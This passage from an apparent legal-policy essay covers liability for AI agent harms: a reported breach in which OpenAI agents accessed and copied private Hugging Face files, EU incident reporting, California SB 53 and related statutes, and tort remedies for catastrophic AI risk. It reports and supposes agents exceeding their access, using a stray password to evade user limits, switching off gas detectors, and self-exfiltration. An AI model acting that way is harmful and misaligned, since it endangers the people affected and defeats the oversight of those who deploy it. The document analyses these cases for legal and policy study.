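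An organisation whose files the agents copied might also sue for copyright infringement. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) describes the download of private code and data hosted on Hugging Face, some of which then appeared in public. A copyright owner does not have to prove that the copying was intentional, which makes the claim attractive. But many courts require some deliberate act by the defendant that caused the copy, and a company whose agent accessed systems it was never meant to access would deny any such act.

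There is no sign that Hugging Face or any of the other organisations had sued by the end of November. This isn't surprising, because the losses were small and the law is uncertain.

### The gap in European incident reporting

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was such an incident.

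The trouble arose because lawmakers first drafted the Act for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, such as a program that screens job applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, they added rules for models, which are to a system roughly what an engine is to a car. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that lawmakers never adapted the definition of a serious incident, so model providers' duty to report such incidents depends on a definition that mentions only systems.

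Under that definition, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, EU law does not treat the company as critical infrastructure, and the Institute finds no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. Harm to property is the remaining possibility, but property in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents broke none. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on harm to property also considers how permanent the damage is, which fits badly when the owner still has the files.

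On the literal wording, then, OpenAI may have had no duty to report one of the most alarming AI incidents so far. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that interpret serious incidents involving models to include serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed, has similar wording, but neither document binds a court. The guidelines could also refer mainly to attacks on a model, such as the theft of its files, but the Institute reasonably concludes that they cover attacks by a model too, because one of their examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment.

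Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market. The main model involved in July was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that a proper report would also have to cover the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

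OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident in May, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason. That explanation is generous to OpenAI, though a company's lawyers, acting in good faith, would probably also advise that the definition is uncertain.

If the warehouse were in Rotterdam, the malfunction case would be simple because two people died. But if the technicians had overslept and arrived after the leak stopped, the agent would have done the same thing and there might be nothing to report. A regulator that hears only about deaths will learn too late which agents switch off gas detectors. The Institute therefore wants the AI Office to clarify whether near misses count, at least when they show that a model has become more dangerous. It also suggests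 protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that reporting is not currently an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator can still use a report to decide what to investigate.

### Investigations and lawsuits

American officials have investigated OpenAI mostly through consumer-protection law. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated that law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Fifteen states then joined in demanding more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Sam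 Altman with questions about the breach (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Two congressmen had already responded in July with a bill that would let the government order dangerous models to be shut down.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the break-ins cannot be the only reason for it.

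Federal prosecutors have political backing to go further. In an executive order signed in June, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That wording fits a criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank much better than a company that loses control of its agent. As of late November, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or any other developer over the break-ins.

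A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. It wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering computers without authorization, and asks for no damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law and cites AB 316. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

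LASST must first show that it has a right to sue, since the agents did not enter its computers. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association, which supports LASST's argument. The anti-hacking law may be harder to satisfy. It applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST would still have to prove what the company knew. LASST could argue that a company "causes" access when it sets an agent running, and a California court would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading of state law.

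Bonta's suit largely avoids the question of intent. One of his claims is that OpenAI misled the public by promising constant oversight and secure testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company did not follow its own policies and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". To show that OpenAI misled the public, Bonta has to prove what it promised and what it did, but not that anyone wanted a break-in.

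His other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community, such as polluting a river. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes when they knew it was poisonous. Bonta would say that OpenAI likewise knew its models were dangerous. But the paint was in thousands of houses and was harming children, whereas he has to rely partly on harm that has not happened yet, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids.

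OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies' failures are a weak defence, although they may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such escapes.

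Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for the company. The total could be vastly larger if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, as California courts have sometimes done. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its testing. As of late November, no court had ruled on his claims, and no fine or settlement had been reported over any of the break-ins.

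## Frontier-AI statutes and their "if a human had done it" tests

In his suit against OpenAI, California's attorney general relies mainly on old rules about public nuisance and misleading the public. Since January 2026 he has also been able to enforce SB 53, which California wrote specifically for frontier models. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws based on it. SB 53 is unusual because it mentions murder by an AI system. The clause that does so describes a kind of disaster that developers have to plan for, and doesn't make it illegal for an AI system to kill.

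### Who has to obey SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale few companies can afford. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

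A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside testers and how it protects the model's files from theft. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, although the statute excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

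SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company breaks the law if it promises a specific test in its safety framework and then skips it, but probably not if it promised only to "consider appropriate testing." This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer in the two invented cases earns several billion dollars a year, so it has all these duties if its model is above the computing threshold. The deployer in the malfunction case has none of them, because it built its agent on somebody else's model. This gap is significant because the deployer was the company that ignored the advice about human approval.

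### The murder clause

Nearly all the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that, if a human had done it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft".

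This last clause uses the fictive approach to require planning, not to convict anyone. SB 53 requires a large developer to consider the possibility that its model will kill people and to write down what it is doing about that. This is much as if a law required hotels to have a fire plan covering arson, which would not itself make arson a crime or entitle a burned guest to damages. A developer that does this planning and follows its own framework has complied, even if its agent later kills sixty people. A developer can also break the law when nobody is hurt, for instance by lying about its tests.

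The clause does not specify the hypothetical human's state of mind. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent cancels an oxygen delivery to save money, and 70 patients die. A human buyer who cancelled it would be a murderer if he wanted the patients to die, but not if he had misread a stock list. Very few malfunctions would count as murder if we assume the human has only the agent's information and aims, but almost any lethal act would count if we ask only whether someone could commit murder by doing the same thing.

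The broader reading makes more sense for planning, because a company should prepare for an agent that kills people by mistake. But the legislature listed murder and left out manslaughter. Those crimes differ mostly in the killer's state of mind, so the omission suggests that the imaginary human's state of mind matters.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

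SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover the misuse case, and a higher death toll alone would not change that. Suppose a chatbot helps a man plan a shooting in which he kills sixty people. The shooting would not qualify, because he did not use one of the listed weapons, the chatbot did not act on its own, and nobody lost control of it. If he had released nerve gas instead, it might qualify. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and have no plan for users like the Florida State University gunman.

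### One death and sixty deaths

Suppose only one technician had entered the machine room in the malfunction case. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the developer might still have to report it. Frontier developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, however many people are harmed.

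SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The attorney general would say the agent had permission only to change temperature schedules and used a stray password to get around that limit. The developer would reply that the agent was still trying to do the job its user had given it, and that the warehouse manager could have switched it off at any time. Both readings are plausible. A sensible developer would report the death anyway, because the report is exempt from public-records requests and a large developer that fails to make a required report risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

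However, the developer might take a long time to find out, since SB 53 does not require the deployer to tell it. If the developer learned that the same agent was running in other cold-storage warehouses, it might have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, which the law requires when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Now suppose the plant was larger and the gas killed sixty people on a nearby housing estate. The death toll is high enough, but murder still looks like the wrong crime. The agent checked a schedule and relied on the machine room being empty. A human who did that would more likely be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list. He could be guilty of murder in California if he knew that ammonia was escaping and consciously ignored the danger to the residents, but it is not clear that the agent had the detector's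 readings.

The attorney general would have a stronger case under the rest of the definition. Using a stray password to enter a safety controller could be a cyberattack, another term that SB 53 leaves undefined. Getting around the user's restrictions also looks a lot like evading the user's control. The developer would argue that the risk was not foreseeable because nobody there had thought about ammonia fans, but its own figure of 6 in 400 would make that argument hard to believe.

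If the attorney general won this argument, the developer would have to report the sixty deaths. If it failed to report them, or had broken a promise in its framework, the attorney general could sue for a civil penalty. Nobody would go to prison under SB 53, and the bereaved families would receive nothing from the suit.

The families would keep all their ordinary claims, because the statute does not limit existing rights or remedies. It might also help them indirectly. Before suing, they could compare the developer's framework with what the company did. California courts also generally presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. The developer would object that SB 53 is a disclosure law and concerns only very large disasters. That objection is fairly strong if one technician died but weaker if sixty people did.

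SB 53 gives only employees a new claim of their own. A frontier developer may not punish safety staff for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the statute, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. This could protect a tester who warned that agents were using stray passwords in industrial buildings. It would probably not protect someone who complained about the slow review queue in the misuse case, because one murder is not a catastrophic risk, though California's general whistleblower law might.

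### What California gave up after SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, the year before. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced it in February 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some costly modified versions.

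SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and barred them from releasing a model if that risk remained. Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from certain weapons, attacks on infrastructure or AI misconduct. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down, a yearly outside audit and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer.

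The attorney general could have sued for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. To decide whether a developer had been careful, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with its competitors and how rigorously it investigated risks. If a corporate group had arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability, the court could have made the affiliated companies pay.

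SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty even if the developer's carelessness had killed only one technician, provided the attorney general showed that the carelessness had also created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. If the model had used $500 million worth of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million, on top of any damages. The bill did not give the technician's family a new claim, but the same carelessness could have supported an ordinary negligence suit.

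Its test for AI misconduct was also broader. It covered any conduct that, if a human had done it, would have been a crime under California's Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Involuntary manslaughter would very probably have qualified. SB 53's shorter list is easier to read, but it omits involuntary manslaughter, the crime that best describes what the warehouse agent did.

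Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints much of his veto message. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he did not want to wait for a catastrophe, and called for clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

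The warehouse deaths support part of Newsom's objection. The agent was dangerous mainly because the deployer let it act without human approval in a building full of ammonia, and a smaller model might have done the same thing. But the objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also covers only the largest models, and its rules depend no more on where people use them than the earlier bill's did.

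After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by three academics and policy experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Its report, published in June 2025, compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. The group concluded that the public needed to see developers' own research on risk. This is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough. The tobacco companies' research was useful to the public partly because smokers and states could use it in lawsuits.

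Wiener's SB 53 grew out of that report, and the committee described the bill as "very light-touch". Amendments weakened it further. According to the committee, they removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, left contractors out of the whistleblower protections and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed incident reporting, so that some events count only if they harm someone.

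The amendments cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, though people sometimes mistakenly describe this as a cut from SB 1047. SB 1047 had no fixed maximum because its penalties depended on the cost of the model. For a model that had used $100 million worth of computing power, the limit for a first violation would also have been $10 million, with higher limits for more expensive models.

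The loss of the reasonable-care duty seems more important than the smaller penalty, although how much it matters depends on whether anyone has been hurt. If someone has died, the family can already sue under negligence law, which requires reasonable care. But if an agent has switched off gas detectors in five warehouses and no one was hurt, no one can sue for negligence. The attorney general might have been able to sue under SB 1047, but under SB 53 he would have to find a broken promise, a misleading statement or a missing report.

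Wiener got a law in return for these concessions. Anthropic supported SB 53, though some industry groups, such as the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

In 2026, New York replaced the text of its tougher bill, the RAISE Act, with one much closer to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the murder clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul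 had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Mondaq.

New York is stricter than California in a few ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement, naming its main owners and a contact person, before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. This registration rule does not require the company to prove that its model is safe. A new state office will receive the reports and can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

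The RAISE Act does not give private individuals a right to sue. It also lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer could blame the deployer, as it could in California. It might also try to argue that the "factor" was the agent's own autonomy, an argument that AB 316 would bar in a California court. The RAISE Act has no such rule, though a New York judge might still find the argument unconvincing.

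Illinois followed in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the statute closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require one for frontier models, and Latham & Watkins (2026) write that the requirement begins in 2028. An outsider checking whether a company ran its promised tests could catch violations that an attorney general would never hear about. But a company that promises little in its framework may pass the audit without doing much to make its models safe. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that victims have no right to sue under this law either.

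The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk has no minimum number of victims and includes serious effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident is causing the trouble that followed the Hugging Face attack.

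The duty to reduce risk is the main difference from SB 53. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it described. In Europe, the Commission can judge a company's measures inadequate even if the company did everything it had promised.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
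|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Publish safety practices; report incidents; have an independent audit from 2028 | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents |
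| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No | No |
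| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

A breach of the AI Act may still help European victims, because it could lead a court to presume that a product was defective under the new product liability rules. A family would have to show that the breached requirement was meant to protect people like them, but it would not have to rely on the Commission to bring a case.

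### The penalties beside a catastrophe

Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $5 billion, so it takes in $1 million in less than two hours. If it skipped a promised test, lied about it and then failed to report the sixty deaths, California might count three violations and seek $3 million in penalties. American regulators value a life at $13 million, which makes sixty deaths a loss of $780 million, and the penalty would be less than 0.5% of that.

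The penalties are also too small to make the company keep an expensive promise. Its revenue is about $96 million a week. If finishing the test delayed a new model by a week, and the delay cost just 2 percent of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $1.9 million. Skipping the test would be cheaper, even if the company were certain to be caught and to pay the maximum penalty for that violation. In Europe the maximum fine would be $150 million, so skipping the test would not be worth the risk.

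The comparison is partly unfair, because California's penalty is for a broken promise and the victims can sue for the deaths. A large tort judgment would frighten the company much more than the attorney general's penalty would, and proof that the company violated its own framework would help the victims win. But the families can sue only after the deaths, and the statute is supposed to influence what the company does beforehand. The legislature could easily have kept the penalty for late paperwork low and set a higher one for companies that knowingly skip safety tests.

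### The Illinois bill to limit liability

An Illinois bill would use the same kind of test to protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) says that a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms caused by its frontier model if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, and if it published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests.

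SB 3444 defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The cause must be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human had done it. The bill includes crimes that require only negligence, so involuntary manslaughter would count. A broad test of this kind would let developers escape liability for more disasters under SB 3444, whereas in SB 1047 it would have made them responsible for more.

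Under the threshold, the developer in the malfunction case would be better off if its agent killed 120 people than if it killed 60. If the gas killed 60 people and hurt nobody else, the families could sue the developer for ordinary negligence. If it killed 120, the families would have to prove that the developer had been reckless, and they would probably fail because it had published its test results and recommended human approval. They could still sue the deployer, because the bill protects only developers, but the deployer has only $5 million of insurance.

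A developer could also meet the publication conditions with little effort. It would write its own protocol, as under SB 53, and the bill does not require the protocol to be any good. A developer with a similar protocol of its own could instead agree to follow the EU's safety requirements, or sign an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models, though the models do not have to pass. A developer need not publish anything new if it does not reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

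OpenAI supports the bill, according to a WIRED article that appears in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). The article says OpenAI had previously opposed most bills that would make AI companies liable, and that several policy experts considered this one more extreme than the bills it had backed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people have the technology.

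Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Another critic told Fortune it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally caused harm through AI.

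Protection from a billion-dollar lawsuit would give a company a much stronger reason to publish and follow a safety protocol than SB 53's $1 million penalty does, and this is probably the best argument for SB 3444. But the protection is valuable to the company because the victims lose their compensation. The bill would also weaken the company's reason to take any precaution that its protocol does not mention. Unlike SB 3444, a better bill would protect developers only if an independent body had found their precautions adequate, and would compensate victims in some other way.

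PPC Land (2026) reported that the bill had reached a Senate committee on AI and social media by February 18 and that the committee had a deadline of April 24. The bill had apparently not become law by early December. In the meantime, Illinois enacted SB 315, which follows the California approach.

### Preemption and the White House accord

Congress could override all three American statutes by making AI regulation a solely federal matter, which lawyers call preemption. Federal law already bars states from setting their own fuel-economy standards for cars, for example. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports instead of compliance with the state's own rule.

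In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 an executive order from President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal one. A disclosure law like SB 53 might be vulnerable to the argument that it forces companies to speak. By early December 2026, Congress had apparently passed no general law preempting state AI statutes.

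The effect of any such law on victims would depend on its wording. If Congress displaced only statutes written for AI, the families in the malfunction case would lose SB 53, which gives them no claim anyway, and perhaps AB 316, but they could still sue for negligence or a defective product. If it displaced all state liability for harm caused by AI, they would lose nearly all their claims, because American tort law is mostly state law.

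The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump has described as "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Some of this resembles the Illinois audit requirement, but no attorney general can seek a penalty from a company for breaking the accord.

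A company could still face legal consequences for breaking a promise it had used to reassure the public. If one of the six advertised that an outside auditor checks its safety controls but had never hired one, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue it for deceiving consumers. California is already making a similar claim against OpenAI over its promises of secure testing. Under Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care, victims might also be able to rely on such promises.

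## Who pays when the damage exceeds what a company owns

A family that wins its lawsuit can collect only what the company and its insurers have. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court awards. If the gas in the malfunction case had killed sixty people, a court might have awarded their families hundreds of millions of dollars, and the deployer, with its $5 million of insurance, could have paid almost none of it.

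The problem also gives people less reason to be careful. A delivery driver with no savings and no insurance has little to lose in a lawsuit, so the threat of one will do little to slow him down. A very large AI company is in the same position if the disaster it might cause is big enough.

### How a $50 billion company can be judgment-proof

Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company cannot lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Liability therefore gives the company a reason to spend only a twentieth of what removing the risk is worth to society.

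If a safety measure costing $200 million would remove the risk, society would be $800 million better off on average. But the company would spend $200 million to save $50 million, so it would skip the measure. It would also gain nothing from a measure that cut the loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way, even though that measure would save society $900 million on average.

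These figures assume strict liability. Negligence sometimes works better, as Ramakrishnan argues. Suppose a safety measure costs $40 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it lowers the company's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million, so the company saves less than the measure costs. Under negligence, if the measure counts as reasonable care, a company that adopts it owes nothing and saves the whole $50 million. But if reasonable care costs $60 million, the company will not pay for it under either rule.

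An AI company valued at more than $1 trillion could still be unable to pay for a $1 trillion loss. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November share sale valued it at around $1.5 trillion. That valuation depends on the profits investors expect in future, and most of it would vanish if the company's model had just caused a disaster. Before the sale, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even with the roughly $100 billion it then raised, it would have less than a quarter of the money needed to cover the loss. The post also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with the victims for the same money.

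Shareholders would not have to make up the difference, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that this privilege rests on the assumption that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, through insurance or a compensation fund, and that nobody can after a catastrophe. If the company puts the risky model into a subsidiary that owns only $100 million, and a court will not make the parent pay, the expected loss falls from $50 million to $100,000.

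### Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called the Illinois liability bill "pretty indefensible", has proposed the best-known remedy. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would make developers strictly liable and raise the damages they pay after smaller accidents.

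For strict liability, he relies on the rule that already covers keeping tigers and blasting with dynamite. The rule applies to uncommon activities that create large risks even when people are careful, and it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. For example, a tiger's owner is strictly liable if it bites a visitor, but probably not if the visitor trips over it while it is asleep.

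In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil favors strict liability because courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether a company should have sold its product at all. Weil compares this with the case of a man who runs someone over in a heavy SUV. The court asks whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. Strict liability would make an AI company consider whether to sell its product at all, because it would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

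Courts may well disagree. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which is more sceptical of tort law, explains that judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Only a few companies train frontier models, which supports Weil's argument. But judges rarely add activities to the list, and they usually do not apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. For example, a dynamite factory is not strictly liable under this rule when a customer blasts carelessly.

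This is a difficulty in the malfunction case, where the developer supplied the model and the deployer ran the agent. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says that a judge would have to decide which steps in such a chain were abnormally dangerous and would apply ordinary negligence to the rest. If the judge decided that only the deployer's step was abnormally dangerous, strict liability would fall on the deployer, which has $5 million.

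### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability does nothing about the $950 billion that the company in the first example could not pay. Weil would make companies pay for this risk earlier, through punitive damages when they cause harm that they can afford to compensate but that could easily have been much worse.

The calculation is like setting a fine for fare dodgers. If a train ticket costs $2 and inspectors catch one dodger in a hundred, a $200 fine makes dodging cost $2 on average. For an AI company, let H be the expected harm that it could never pay for, and let p be the chance that the same release leads to a smaller case in which it can pay. When deciding whether to release the model, the company expects to pay p × D if a court would award D in punitive damages in the smaller case. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil aims for a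 company to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm it expects to cause. So p × D should equal H, which means D should be H divided by p.

If a model killed all eight billion people, the loss would be $80 quadrillion at $10 million a life, a round figure that Weil's interviewer uses. At odds of one in a billion, the expected harm is $80 million. If there is also a 1-in-100 chance that the model causes harm that a court can compensate, the award in that case should be $80 million divided by 1/100, or $8 billion, which a company worth $50 billion could pay.

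Now suppose the chance of extinction is one in a million. The expected harm is $80 billion, and with the same 1-in-100 chance of a compensable case, the award should be $8 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's market value. No company could pay this, so the remedy runs into the same limit it was meant to get around. The company worth $50 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full. Its expected loss would therefore be at most a hundredth of $50 billion, or $500 million, which is 1/160 of the expected harm.

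The same thing happens with the first example. A 1-in-1,000 chance of the $950 billion in unpaid damage is an expected harm of $950 million. With a 1-in-100 chance of a compensable case, the award would be $95 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. If compensable cases were ten times as likely, the award would be $9.5 billion, which the company could afford.

Weil recognises this limit, writing that if there are 1,000 of these smaller cases, or "warning shots", for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that sum. Nobody knows the real ratio. The remedy works best when a system fails often and mildly before it fails badly, so it is least useful for a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

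Weil's best-known example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), leaves out a step: dividing the expected harm by the probability of a lawsuit. In the example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks 100 people into taking a risky drug, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages. This total is right only if a lawsuit like this one was almost certain when the company released the system. If the chance was one in ten, the company expected to pay only $200 million, and the total award should have been $20 billion.

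### Whether courts could make such awards

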